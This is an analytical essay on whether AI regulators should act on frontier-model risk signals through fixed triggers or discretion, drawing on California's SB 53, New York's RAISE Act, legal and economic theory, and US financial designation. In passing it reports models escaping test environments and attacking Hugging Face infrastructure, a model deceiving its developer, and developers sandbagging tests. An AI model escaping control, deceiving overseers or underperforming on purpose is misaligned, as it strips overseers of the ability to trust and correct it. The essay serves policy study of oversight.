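# Rules and regulatory discretion in acting on AI risk signals without predefined triggers

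## How monitoring leads, or fails to lead, to intervention

Regulatory discretion is an official's lawful freedom to decide whether and how to act in a particular case. It matters in AI policy because several governments now regularly collect information about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, but few have settled what they should do in response. Some laws specify in advance what happens when a given condition is met, while others leave the decision to an official's judgment. Many do neither, so officials accumulate reports without instructions for acting on them.

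Suppose a developer in California tests its newest model every month on 100 simulated company networks and counts how many the model takes over without human help. The count is 11 in January, 17 in February, 28 in March and 43 in April. The developer's published safety plan promises extra safeguards at 50. It sends the counts to the state each month, which is more often than the law requires, and nobody has come to harm. Who may act at this point, and what may they do?

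The developer is free to continue or slow down. Officials at California's Office of Emergency Services may read the numbers and call the company, but nothing in SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI law, lets them order it to do anything about the model. Whether they should have that power depends a good deal on how a legislature would word it, and a few terms help distinguish the options.

The April count of 43 is a signal, meaning information that suggests a danger may be growing but does not by itself require anyone to act. A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that requires or permits a stated action when it is met, for instance "if the model breaks into a real network, the developer must cut off outside access within a day". A trigger set as a number, such as 50 networks out of 100, is a threshold.

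Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. The content of a rule is settled before the conduct it governs. If a rule bars developers from releasing a model that scores 50 or more, everyone can tell in advance that releasing one that scores 43 is lawful. A standard uses general words, and its content is settled only when someone applies it. If a standard bars developers from releasing a model that poses an imminent hazard to computer networks, someone has to use discretion to decide whether a model that scores 43 does so. Thresholds don't always remove discretion, because a statute may require the state to act at 50 or only permit it to. Under guided discretion, which falls between the two, a score of 50 suggests a particular action and officials may depart from it, usually with reasons.

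### Five steps from a signal to an order

Five steps lead from the April count to a lasting, binding restriction: signal, assessment, formal finding, order and review. The process can fail at any of them.

Someone must have a duty to notice a signal and pass it on. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, by the legal research institute LawAI, roughly 1,200 AI agents were involved, and 700 of them joined the attack. In its proposed amendments to SB 53, a California law that requires incident reporting, LawAI concluded that the definition of a "critical safety incident" will often not cover a model that escapes and commits a cyberattack. Three of the definition's four categories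 apply only after serious harm has occurred. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer, but only if the episode demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", which a developer can rarely be sure of.

Assessment means working out what the signal amounts to. The invented model may have learned to break into networks in general, or only into these 100, having practiced on similar ones. Officials who guess wrong either intervene when there is no serious danger (a false alarm) or do nothing when there is one (a missed danger). To do better than guess, they need expertise and the right to ask for more information. LawAI points out that under SB 53 the emergency office cannot require a technical investigation or even a follow-up report. The volume of filings is also a problem. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for its restraint but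 warns that quarterly filings from companies where nothing has changed could bury the ones that matter.

A formal finding is an official's decision that the facts meet a test in the statute. It gives the official's opinion legal effect, so it requires both a test and an official with authority to apply it. If the statute contains no test, the official cannot make a finding, and monitoring does not lead to intervention. Even with a test such as "imminent hazard", if each month looks only somewhat worse than the last, the official may never have an obvious reason to make a finding she declined to make the month before.

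An order requires a named company to do something or to stop doing it. Officials need the legal power to issue one, and the company must be able to comply. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, for example, but cannot recall copies that have already left them. An emergency order takes effect before the usual hearing or rulemaking. Officials may also choose not to act even when they have the power and the grounds to do so, which is called forbearance.

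Review is a re-examination of an order by a court or by the agency that issued it. It is part of due process, which requires the state to give anyone it restricts notice, reasons, a hearing and impartial review. Judges need a record to review, and they may strike down a sound order because officials wrote too little down. Review may also come too late to prevent the damage from a mistaken order. The prospect of review affects the earlier steps too, since an official who expects to defend a finding in court will want more evidence than a graph with four data points.

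### Whom a law covers, and when officials may act

Arguments about AI thresholds often confuse which companies a law covers with when the authority may act against them. SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These thresholds determine who must file reports. Exceeding them does not give the authority power to intervene, and a company can exceed both with a harmless model. A legislature can decide coverage and the grounds for intervention separately. It could cover three companies and let officials act on slight suspicion, or cover hundreds and allow action only after a disaster.

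Computing power is a fairly good measure for deciding which models a rule should cover. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper on LawAI's site, explains that developers can estimate it before training begins and outsiders can check it. But computing power is a poor guide to when officials should act. It is a proxy for ability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and such an indirect measure tends to diverge from the actual risk.

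Compute thresholds may become outdated quickly. Reason Foundation reports that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that pace, a model with the same abilities as one that needed 10^26 operations when California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 would need half as many by January 2027, and would fall outside the law's definition. Something like this may already have happened, as LawAI notes that public data do not confirm whether the internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was above the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions to the legislature every year, but it cannot make them itself. Elsewhere, officials can cover such a model by designation, a decision that places a named company or model under stricter duties, as the European Commission may do with general-purpose models.

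### What officials in California and New York receive, and what they may do

Legislatures can require companies to report to the state without giving the state the power to change what those companies do, and two American states have done so.

The Californian provisions below come from the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The New York provisions come from the amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the original in December 2025 and the amendment in March 2026. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so New York's officials receive nothing under it yet.

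| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
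| Summaries of risk from a large developer's internal use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts |
| Authority to share those summaries with other agencies | None in the Act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for reporting failures and the like | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
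| Power to stop or restrict a model because it is dangerous | None in the Act | None in the Act |

The Californian official who reads the April count has no authority under SB 53 even to forward it to the governor. Her New York counterpart could send it to the attorney general and write regulations requiring fuller reports. Neither official could tell the developer to wait. Both Acts leave remedies under other laws untouched, and a prosecutor might find a usable power there, but legislators wrote those laws for other problems. The federal government turned to such a law in June 2026, when it used an export-control directive against two Anthropic models.

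Some provisions come close to a power to stop. In both states the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework, so the invented company's promise about 50 networks has some legal force. But the company chose that number and may change it, provided that it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. With the count at 43, it could raise the limit to 70. A penalty of $1 million is also less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered.

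New York's Act also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement and have paid their share of the office's costs. The statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts. Although this requirement resembles a license, the Act gives the office no ground for rejecting a statement because the model is dangerous. A developer that never files faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, plus whatever it owes.

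Legislators had considered going further. California's SB 1047 included a "kill switch", a duty on developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of laws and bills up to June 2026, found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained one. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that in September, after the summer's escapes, Newsom asked his agencies how the state might require a kill switch.

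*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), a November press release, recommends that companies prepare verified shutdown protocols and, separately, that the state gain authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. As of December 1, this was still a proposal. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, reported that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

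### Whether danger arrives at an identifiable point

A predefined trigger is useful only if there is a distinct point at which risk warrants action, and some people doubt that AI has one. The Governor of California's release predicts that without stronger oversight the risk of catastrophe "will mount" as the technology grows more powerful, which suggests a gradual rise. There are decent reasons to expect this. Ability tends to rise with computing power, which developers can add by degrees. Danger also depends on who has access to a model, how good its safeguards are and how quickly defenders repair their systems, all of which shift from month to month. Even if there were a distinct threshold, the developer might not see it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* observes that a model's abilities may be hard to know even after it is built. On this view, any numerical trigger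 will take effect too early or too late, so someone has to judge the trend.

Others reply that some dangers emerge at an identifiable moment. CSIS says Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a restricted release in April 2026, crossed a capability threshold. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own, and an administration hostile to AI regulation began to consider government review before release. LawAI likewise wants the law to list observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, and require each to be reported whether or not harm follows. The evidence on both sides is limited, since the governor's sentence comes from a press release arguing for new powers and CSIS infers its threshold from one model and the official reaction to it.

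The invented counts also show why the two views are more compatible than they look. Suppose that to take over a network, the model must succeed at ten independent, equally hard steps. If its chance of success at each step is *p*, its chance of finishing is *p*^10. If this underlying ability, *p*, is 80% in January and rises by an even four points a month, the model takes over about 11 networks in 100 in January, 17 in February, 28 in March and 43 in April. In May, *p* would reach 96% and the count would reach 66.

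The count would therefore jump past 50 without anything unusual happening inside the model, and officials who had waited for 50 would learn of 66. This supports letting them act on the trend in April, but it equally supports a better trigger, because one set at 90% on the individual steps would have gone off in April. LawAI proposes a duty that could cover such a trend, requiring developers to update the state within 24 hours when a risk substantially exceeds the level last reported. The rise from 28 to 43 might qualify. But "substantially" is a standard that the developer would be the first to apply, and the update would still go to an office that cannot order anything.

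## What a fixed trigger gains and loses compared with judgment

Suppose California's legislature decided to let the state's emergency office order a developer to stop. The legislature could write the grounds for an order as a trigger, such as 50 networks out of 100, or as a standard, such as "imminent hazard", that officials would apply case by case. AI law offers little experience with triggers that halt a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives two prominent examples of compute thresholds. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold at 10^26. Both thresholds impose duties on developers, but neither halts a model. The main arguments for and against triggers are older than these laws and come from work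 on legal drafting, stock fraud and inflation.

### The cost of deciding in advance

Whether the legislature picks a rule or a standard, someone has to decide how much danger is too much. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that the choice is largely about when to do that work. Lawmakers who write a rule do it once, before anyone acts, while those who write a standard put it off, so each company has to predict what officials will decide and officials have to analyze each case that reaches them. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write and less to use, and they are worth the extra effort when similar cases come up often.

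Suppose experts need 30 months of work to set a sound trigger and one month to apply it to each model, while judging a model from scratch takes four months. The trigger starts to save work after the tenth case. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimated that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. If three companies each do two, officials face six cases a year. Judgment then takes less work over one year (24 months against 36), but the trigger takes less over two (42 against 48), provided it is still sound in the second year.

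A fixed trigger may become outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a metric that works now may work less well in a year, and gives the computing power used to pre-train a model as an example of a proxy that went wrong. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), which comments on a draft of the state's AI policy report, lists two causes besides efficiency gains. Developers use distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one), and they get better answers by letting a model compute for longer when it responds. An old threshold may then miss small models that have become dangerous, cover large ones that have turned out to be harmless, or both.

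Fixed triggers can become outdated, as the EU found with its AI Act. According to Leicht's *A Moving Target*, the drafters first aimed at deployed systems, then added compute thresholds when general-purpose models took over, and then saw developers shift toward using more computing power after training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accordingly calls for thresholds that the state can readily update. But each update repeats some of the drafting work, which weakens the case for having a trigger. Lawmakers may also see little reward for the effort because, as Leicht points out, a law with a trigger has no visible effect until someone meets its condition.

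However, a count of training runs understates how often officials would have to decide. The hypothetical developer in California reports every month, so officials would face 12 similar decisions a year about a single model. They could reuse a trigger for a recurring event, such as a model escaping its test environment, many times before the trigger became outdated. They would get much less use out of a trigger for an ability that no model has yet shown.

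Kaplow's other main argument is that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out what it requires, which is usually easier under a rule. This matters a great deal for millions of motorists and probably less for a handful of AI developers with large legal departments. But even good lawyers cannot predict how a standard will be applied when nobody agrees on what it measures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that many developers now assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, and that they choose different baselines. Two developers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model in good faith.

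Arnold and Bernardo answer the common complaint that thresholds are crude by pointing out that governments set speed limits even though the choice of 65 miles per hour over 66 is arbitrary. Kaplow goes further and separates how complex a law is from when someone decides its content, so a rule can be elaborate and an official can still apply a standard crudely. The legislature could fix a trigger in advance that combined computing power, success on the individual steps and the speed of improvement, instead of a single number such as 50. Arnold and Bernardo suggest something similar, with computing power as a first filter, followed by tests of ability.

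Even that would measure ability rather than the likelihood and severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points to recent work on quantitative risk tiers and modeled scenarios as a way to connect the two. A legislature could write such tiers into a trigger, but only for scenarios someone had anticipated.

### Harms that lawmakers did not foresee

In the late nineteenth century, some German households tapped electricity lines without paying. German law defined theft as taking an asset out of another person's possession. The supreme court decided that electricity was not an asset, refused to extend the offense by analogy, and acquitted the defendants. The legislature added a new offense in 1900. *Incomplete Law* (Pistor and Xu, 2003) uses the episode to show how a new technology can open a gap in a law that had worked well enough before.

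They call a law complete if it unambiguously specifies every harmful action, and they argue that no general law can be. Lawmakers may list particular actions and miss some, as German lawmakers did with theft. Or they may describe a bad outcome in broad terms and leave the boundaries unclear, as in the law on liability for damage. A fixed trigger can miss cases in much the same way as a list. LawAI found such a gap for escaped models in SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. The term "imminent hazard" would cover an escape more easily, but somebody would have to decide that it did.

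Pistor and Xu call the authority to make such decisions residual lawmaking power, and they ask who should hold it. Legislatures usually take years to change a statute. Courts can adapt the law to new facts, but they have to wait for someone to bring a case, which mostly happens after the harm. Regulators can investigate and intervene on their own initiative even when no rule has been broken, much as police can stop a car because something about the driving looks wrong.

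Such supervision is expensive, and Pistor and Xu think it worthwhile only when harm would spread widely and courts could not fully remedy it afterward. Their examples are medicines, nuclear power plants and aviation, where they say that only "an accumulation of indicators" may reveal which actions are dangerous. The monthly counts from California are indicators of this kind. Only some AI harms meet Pistor and Xu's test. No court can recall a model whose files have leaked, but a customer who loses money on a chatbot's bad tax advice can sue. Officials can also wait longer while a model exists only on its developer's servers, unless it could do serious damage before anyone noticed.

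AI only partly meets another of their conditions, that harmful conduct comes in recognizable types. A regulator can keep its costs down by looking for those types, but without them it has to watch every company continuously. Officials know a few types in AI, such as the theft of a model's files, but many dangers have no settled description. There are so few frontier developers, however, that watching them all closely is feasible.

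Pistor and Xu expect the law to fail most badly when the possible harm is large and nobody can yet specify the actions that would cause it. This fairly describes frontier AI. They suggest letting regulators bring such an area under control once they have enough evidence. They cite the US Securities Act of 1933, which lets the Securities and Exchange Commission "make, amend, and rescind" rules as necessary. They also warn that a body that both makes and enforces law strains the division of powers.

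Pistor and Xu's argument supports discretion to write new rules better than it supports discretion to judge one model at a time. They are wary of law made for a single case. American legislatures used to incorporate companies one by one through special bills, which led to allegations of corruption, and Delaware amended its constitution in 1897 to prohibit the practice. An order against a single model has some of the same drawbacks. It can fit the facts closely, but it gives other developers little guidance and encourages each of them to lobby for its own arrangement. Pistor and Xu also assume that legislatures, courts and regulators all pursue the public good, and they set aside the possibility that an industry may capture its regulator. That is a significant omission for AI, because the companies hold so much of the expertise.

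### Why officials who choose freely can do worse

Even honest, well-informed officials can do worse by choosing the best action each time than by following a rule. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once houses exist, however, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. Builders know this, so they build, and the government pays for the protection. If the government had committed to building no dams or levees, and people had believed it, they would not have built houses there.

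The general argument takes two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies, x₁ and x₂ the decisions of companies or households, and S the welfare of society. The first decision, x₁, depends partly on what people expect π₂ to be. By the second period x₁ is in the past, and a government looking for the best π₂ solves

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government that could bind itself at the outset would add one more term to the left-hand side:

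(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

This term is the effect of the expected policy on what people do beforehand. A government that chooses freely in the second period ignores it, so its choice is the best one only if the term happens to be zero. This problem is known as time inconsistency, and the background paper to the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics treats it as fundamental to many policy decisions. It can arise even with a good government and an undivided society. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that it arises even if all households are identical.

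An AI developer could exploit officials' discretion in the same way as the builders. Suppose safeguards would cost the developer 2 before release, and without them the model will do harm worth 10. By the time officials find out, hospitals and banks depend on the model, and shutting it down would cost 12. An official who compares 10 with 12 leaves the model running. The developer foresees this and skips the safeguards. If the law required a shutdown regardless of the disruption, and the developer believed officials would carry it out, the developer would spend the 2 on safeguards and the shutdown would be unnecessary.

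The trigger works here only because it requires action. If it merely permitted an order, the official would again have to compare 10 with 12. Kaplow's rules bind companies, while Kydland and Prescott's bind the government, and a trigger may bind only companies. People must also believe the requirement will last, since a legislature faced with closing hospitals might repeal it within a week.

Regulatory discretion can also lead people to expect too much intervention. Kydland and Prescott suspected that oil companies were holding back investment because they expected price controls later. A developer that expects officials to use every alarming test result against it has a similar reason to run fewer tests. An authority that relies on developers for its signals might therefore learn more if it committed in advance not to issue an order based on certain reports alone.

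The main premise, that companies anticipate what the government will do, can safely be assumed for frontier developers. Knowing which rule should bind the government is harder. Kydland and Prescott wanted economists to predict how different rules would perform and then pick one that worked well, but they admitted that nobody yet had a tested theory of economic fluctuations, and nobody has a tested theory of AI progress either.

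Kydland and Prescott also wanted rules to be simple, so that everyone could see when a policymaker departed from them, and hard to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, a two-year delay before new rules took effect. If algorithmic efficiency kept doubling every 16 months, a developer could achieve the same abilities after that delay with about 35% of the computing power, so a compute threshold would be badly out of date on the day it came into force. Their reason for binding policymakers was "not that they are stupid or evil", and following a rule that ages this quickly can lead to worse decisions than a fairly ordinary official would make.

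### Starting with principles and moving to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes changing the specificity of developers' duties as knowledge improves. These duties can range from a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to a rule requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities under a set protocol. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that does not yet know which conduct would best serve its aims.

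They recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently building up the regulator's abilities. Some requirements could be rules from the start, and the overall approach should probably become more rule-based over time. This fits Kaplow's reasoning, because judging cases under a principle provides much of the knowledge needed to write a rule.

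The recommendation rests on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if these are wrong. They assume that AI risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and that many safety practices are still immature. They also assume that developers are best placed to improve those practices, but that their incentives differ from the public interest. The last three assumptions are that regulators have limited expertise and information, that regulators are better at assessing what a company does than at writing detailed rules for it, and that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

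The most doubtful assumption seems to be that regulators are better at assessing companies than at writing rules. Officials who lack expertise and information may be bad at both. California's emergency office, with its limited access to information, would struggle to judge whether a model was "safe and secure". Close oversight is therefore essential to the proposal. A state that adopted the principles now but delayed the oversight would in practice let developers decide what the principles meant.

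For the power to stop a model, the argument favors broad grounds at first and more specific triggers later. Some advocates want rules sooner, though they mean different things by "rules". *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a proposal from the advocacy group ARI, calls for a "rules-based approach" with a clearly defined procedure for restricting or pausing a model's deployment. Officials could use it when a developer violates clear standards or when a model poses "substantial risks to public safety". The second ground is itself a standard, so ARI would settle the procedure in advance but still leave officials to judge the danger.

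### An illustration with 20 models

In an illustrative case, 4 of 20 models are dangerous, a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, and a missed danger does 10. A fixed trigger that stops 8 models, 3 of them dangerous, produces 5 false alarms and misses 1 danger, for a total harm of 5 + 10 = 15. Errors of judgment would have to do less than 15 units of harm for judgment to beat this trigger.

A regulator using judgment stops 10% of the 16 harmless models and a share *a* of the dangerous ones. Stopping the harmless models costs 1.6 on average, so the total expected cost is 1.6 + 40(1 − *a*). This is below 15 only if the regulator stops more than 66.5% of the dangerous models.

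| Approach | Harmless models stopped | Dangerous models missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop nothing | 0 | 4 | 40 |
| Stop everything | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Fixed trigger | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| Judgment that catches half of the dangerous models | 1.6 | 2 | 21.6 |
| Judgment that catches three quarters | 1.6 | 1 | 11.6 |

The trigger does hardly better than stopping everything, because a missed danger does so much more harm than a false alarm. If the harm from a missed danger were set at only 2, judgment would need to catch a third of the dangerous models to match the trigger. If it were set at 100, judgment would need to catch about 74%, close to the trigger's 75%. As the harm grows more severe, the number of harmless models each approach stops matters less and the better choice is the one that misses fewer dangerous models, so severe harm is not in itself an argument for discretion.

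With so few dangerous models, luck also matters. Suppose a regulator has a 75% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The regulator's average loss is 11.6, lower than the trigger's 15, but about one time in four the regulator will catch two or fewer and do worse than the trigger.

Nobody has measured *a* for officials judging frontier models. The example leaves out the cost of employing those officials, the time they take to decide, and any reluctance to use their powers, which could keep *a* low even if they are skilled. It also assumes that every dangerous model is equally dangerous, but a single one might do more harm than all the others combined.

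### When developers know where the trigger is

The example also treats the 20 models as fixed, but developers who know the trigger can adjust their models to it. Suppose a developer gets one of the three dangerous models that the trigger would have stopped below it without making the model safer. This can reverse the comparison, because the trigger now misses two dangerous models and costs 25, and judgment does better if it catches more than about 42% of the dangerous models.

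Leicht describes two ways a developer can manipulate a test that decides when a law applies. It can train a model specifically for the test, or it can sandbag, deliberately making the model underperform so that the law does not cover it. Leicht doubted that the leading tests at the time could prevent either. Leicht also thought that a vaguer condition, such as the decision of an expert panel, would leave companies with too much uncertainty.

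Some measures are harder to manipulate than others. Arnold and Bernardo consider training compute difficult to evade because it still contributes a great deal to what a model can do, although distillation can produce a model with similar performance using much less. Test scores measure the danger more directly, but the developer often produces them. The hypothetical California developer, which runs its own test, could hold its count at 49 by choosing better-defended networks.

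Drawing on Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes thresholds that change with the pace of progress across the industry. Developers would find it harder to time their releases around these than around a fixed number. The paper reports that bank regulators saw strategic behavior around fixed thresholds too, but the experience of banks is limited evidence about AI developers. Moving thresholds also make planning harder for developers who don't intend to evade them.

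A fixed trigger can reduce danger without anyone issuing an order, as when a developer stays below 50 by making its model less able to break into networks. A vague standard is less likely to have this effect, because the developer does not know what to aim for. But a developer might instead evade a fixed trigger by lowering the score without lowering the danger, and legislators should probably worry more about that than about whether 50 is exactly the right number.

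Developers can also try to influence judgment. An official deciding a case depends on the developer for many of the facts, including how much a delay would cost, and the developer has an interest in presenting them in its own favor. But the official can notice things that the trigger's drafters did not think of. If a company's last three models had all scored 49, just below the trigger, she could treat that as a reason to investigate, even though all three releases would be lawful under the fixed trigger.

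## Designation: how US financial regulators single out a company

Since 2010, US financial regulators have been able to put a company under stricter supervision if they judge that its collapse might damage the whole financial system, even if the company has not broken a rule or crossed a threshold. This power comes from Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main law Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis.

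The power to designate a company belongs to the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which the Treasury Secretary chairs. Its voting members include the heads of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), the Securities and Exchange Commission and other financial agencies. FSOC can designate nonbank financial companies, such as insurers and consumer lenders, which do mainly financial business but are not bank holding companies. The Federal Reserve already supervises bank holding companies, but in 2008 it did not supervise American International Group (AIG), an insurer that the government rescued because its losses endangered other firms.

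### What section 113 allows

FSOC may designate a company on either of two grounds, according to the copy of the statute in LegalFix's *Authority to require supervision and regulation of certain nonbank financial companies*. The first is that "material financial distress" at the company could threaten US financial stability. The second is that the company's activities could do so because of their nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix, even if the company is healthy. Both grounds concern what could happen, so FSOC does not have to show that harm has begun. Congress did not define "threat to the financial stability of the United States".

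The statute, which Counsel Stack also publishes, lists ten factors that FSOC must consider. Several concern the company's finances: its borrowing relative to its capital, its off-balance-sheet exposures, its assets, and its liabilities, including how much it relies on short-term funding. Others concern its place in the economy, including its dealings with other large financial firms and its importance as a source of credit, both generally and for low-income, minority or underserved communities. FSOC must also consider the company's mix of activities, whether it owns assets or manages them for others, and how closely other agencies already regulate it. It may add any other risk-related factor it considers appropriate.

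Congress attached no numbers or weights to these factors. In 2012, FSOC decided to start with companies that had at least $50 billion in assets and also crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. Meeting these criteria led only to further review, not automatic designation. FSOC dropped this numerical screen in 2019.

FSOC can designate a company only if two-thirds of the voting members then serving vote for it, including the Treasury Secretary, who can therefore block a designation alone. When all ten voting seats are filled, seven members have to agree. FSOC must also consult the company's main regulator, if it has one, before making a final decision.

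FSOC can waive or modify the usual notice and hearing by the same two-thirds vote if it finds this necessary or appropriate to prevent or reduce a threat. The company gets its hearing afterward.

| Step | Ordinary designation | Emergency waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the company | In writing, with reasons, before the final decision | Within 24 hours after FSOC grants the waiver |
| Company's request for a hearing | Within 30 days of receiving the notice | Within 10 days of receiving the notice |
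| Hearing | Within 30 days of FSOC receiving the request | Within 15 days of FSOC receiving the request |
| Final decision | Within 60 days after the hearing | Within 30 days after the hearing |
| Lawsuit | Within 30 days of receiving notice of the final decision | The same |
| Re-examination of the designation | At least once a year | The same |

If the company and FSOC take all the time allowed, an ordinary designation becomes final 120 days after the notice, and an emergency one 55 days after. A company that does not request a hearing on an ordinary designation receives the final decision within 10 days after the deadline for requesting one. At a hearing, the company has a right to submit written material, but it can testify or argue in person only if FSOC agrees.

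A designated company may sue in federal court in Washington, D.C., or in the district where it has its home office. The court can only dismiss the case or order FSOC to rescind the designation, and it reviews only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". Under that test, judges examine the agency's reasoning, including whether it considered the factors it had to and explained any change of position, rather than deciding for themselves whether the company is dangerous.

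Designation places a company under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, which examines it and sets its prudential standards (requirements on matters such as liquidity and risk management). Designation itself does not order the company to stop doing anything. Once FSOC decides that a company needs closer supervision, the Federal Reserve uses its own staff and experience to decide what that supervision involves.

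### Four designations, and none since 2014

FSOC designated AIG and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, on July 8, 2013. It added the insurers Prudential Financial in September 2013 and MetLife on December 18, 2014 (Dechert, *And Then There Was One*, 2017).

MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington struck down its designation on three grounds. One was that FSOC had departed from its 2012 guidance without explanation. The guidance said FSOC would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but with MetLife it assumed that distress had occurred and considered only the consequences. Collyer accepted that an agency may change its approach, but ruled that it must acknowledge and explain the change, and FSOC had denied making one.

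Her second ground was that FSOC had described how trouble at MetLife could spread to the firms that dealt with it, without estimating their losses or showing how these would destabilize the market. Finally, FSOC had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Collyer thought the cost was relevant to risk, partly because a high enough cost could itself weaken the company.

The ruling did not establish that MetLife was safe, and FSOC might have won on the same facts with a better-argued decision. The government appealed. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *another sifi designation falls* (2017), the appeal was on hold in 2017 while the Treasury reviewed designation on President Trump's orders. FSOC dropped the case in January 2018.

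The other three companies persuaded FSOC to end their designations. GE Capital was the first, in June 2016, after reorganizing and selling many of its financial businesses. Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew called designation "a two-way process" in the Treasury's announcement. GE Capital's case is the best evidence that designation can reduce a risk and then end, although General Electric may have had commercial reasons to shrink its lending arm anyway.

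FSOC released AIG in September 2017, although three members voted against doing so, including the chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It released Prudential in October 2018 (Regulation Tomorrow, *the last sifi falls*, 2018). Braun (2021) notes that by then the Treasury had indicated that it would change how designation worked. Both insurers were released under an administration skeptical of the power to designate companies, so their releases are weaker evidence than GE Capital's that the risk had fallen.

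FSOC has not designated a nonbank since MetLife, and no company has been under designation since Prudential's release. In July 2026 the inspectors general who oversee the financial agencies published CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), which covers December 2019 to July 2024. They found that FSOC's designations committee never met in that time, although its charter required a meeting every quarter. FSOC explained that nobody had identified or selected a company for designation.

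Two other FSOC committees continued to meet regularly to look for threats, and the member agencies told the auditors that FSOC could do its job without the designations committee. The auditors accepted this and suggested rewriting the charter so that the committee would have to meet only when a company was already under in-depth review. This would simplify the charter, but it would also remove the only regular occasion when officials had to ask whether any company deserved a review.

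### How guidance changes the power while the statute stays the same

Congress has not changed section 113's basic test, but FSOC has repeatedly changed how hard it is to meet by publishing interpretive guidance on how it expects to use its discretion. FSOC made the test harder to meet in 2019 under the Trump administration and easier in November 2023 under the Biden administration. On March 25, 2026, it voted unanimously to propose making the test harder to meet again. The comparison below draws on that proposal, *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies*.

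| | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance and framework | March 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where FSOC starts | With risky activities across the market | With whichever tool suits the risk | With risky activities across the market |
| Cost-benefit analysis before designation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assessment of how likely distress is | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meaning of "threat" to financial stability | Impairment that could do "severe damage" to the broader economy | Events that could "substantially impair" the system's ability to support economic activity | Impairment that could do "severe damage" to the broader economy |

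Under the activities-based approach, FSOC first looks for products or practices that could endanger the financial system regardless of which company engages in them. It then works with the agencies that regulate the companies involved, and considers designating a single company only if the risk "cannot be, or is not, adequately addressed" in this way. The 2026 proposal would add a procedure for FSOC to notify an agency of a risk in writing and request a written plan by a set date. FSOC can recommend stricter rules to the agency but cannot impose them.

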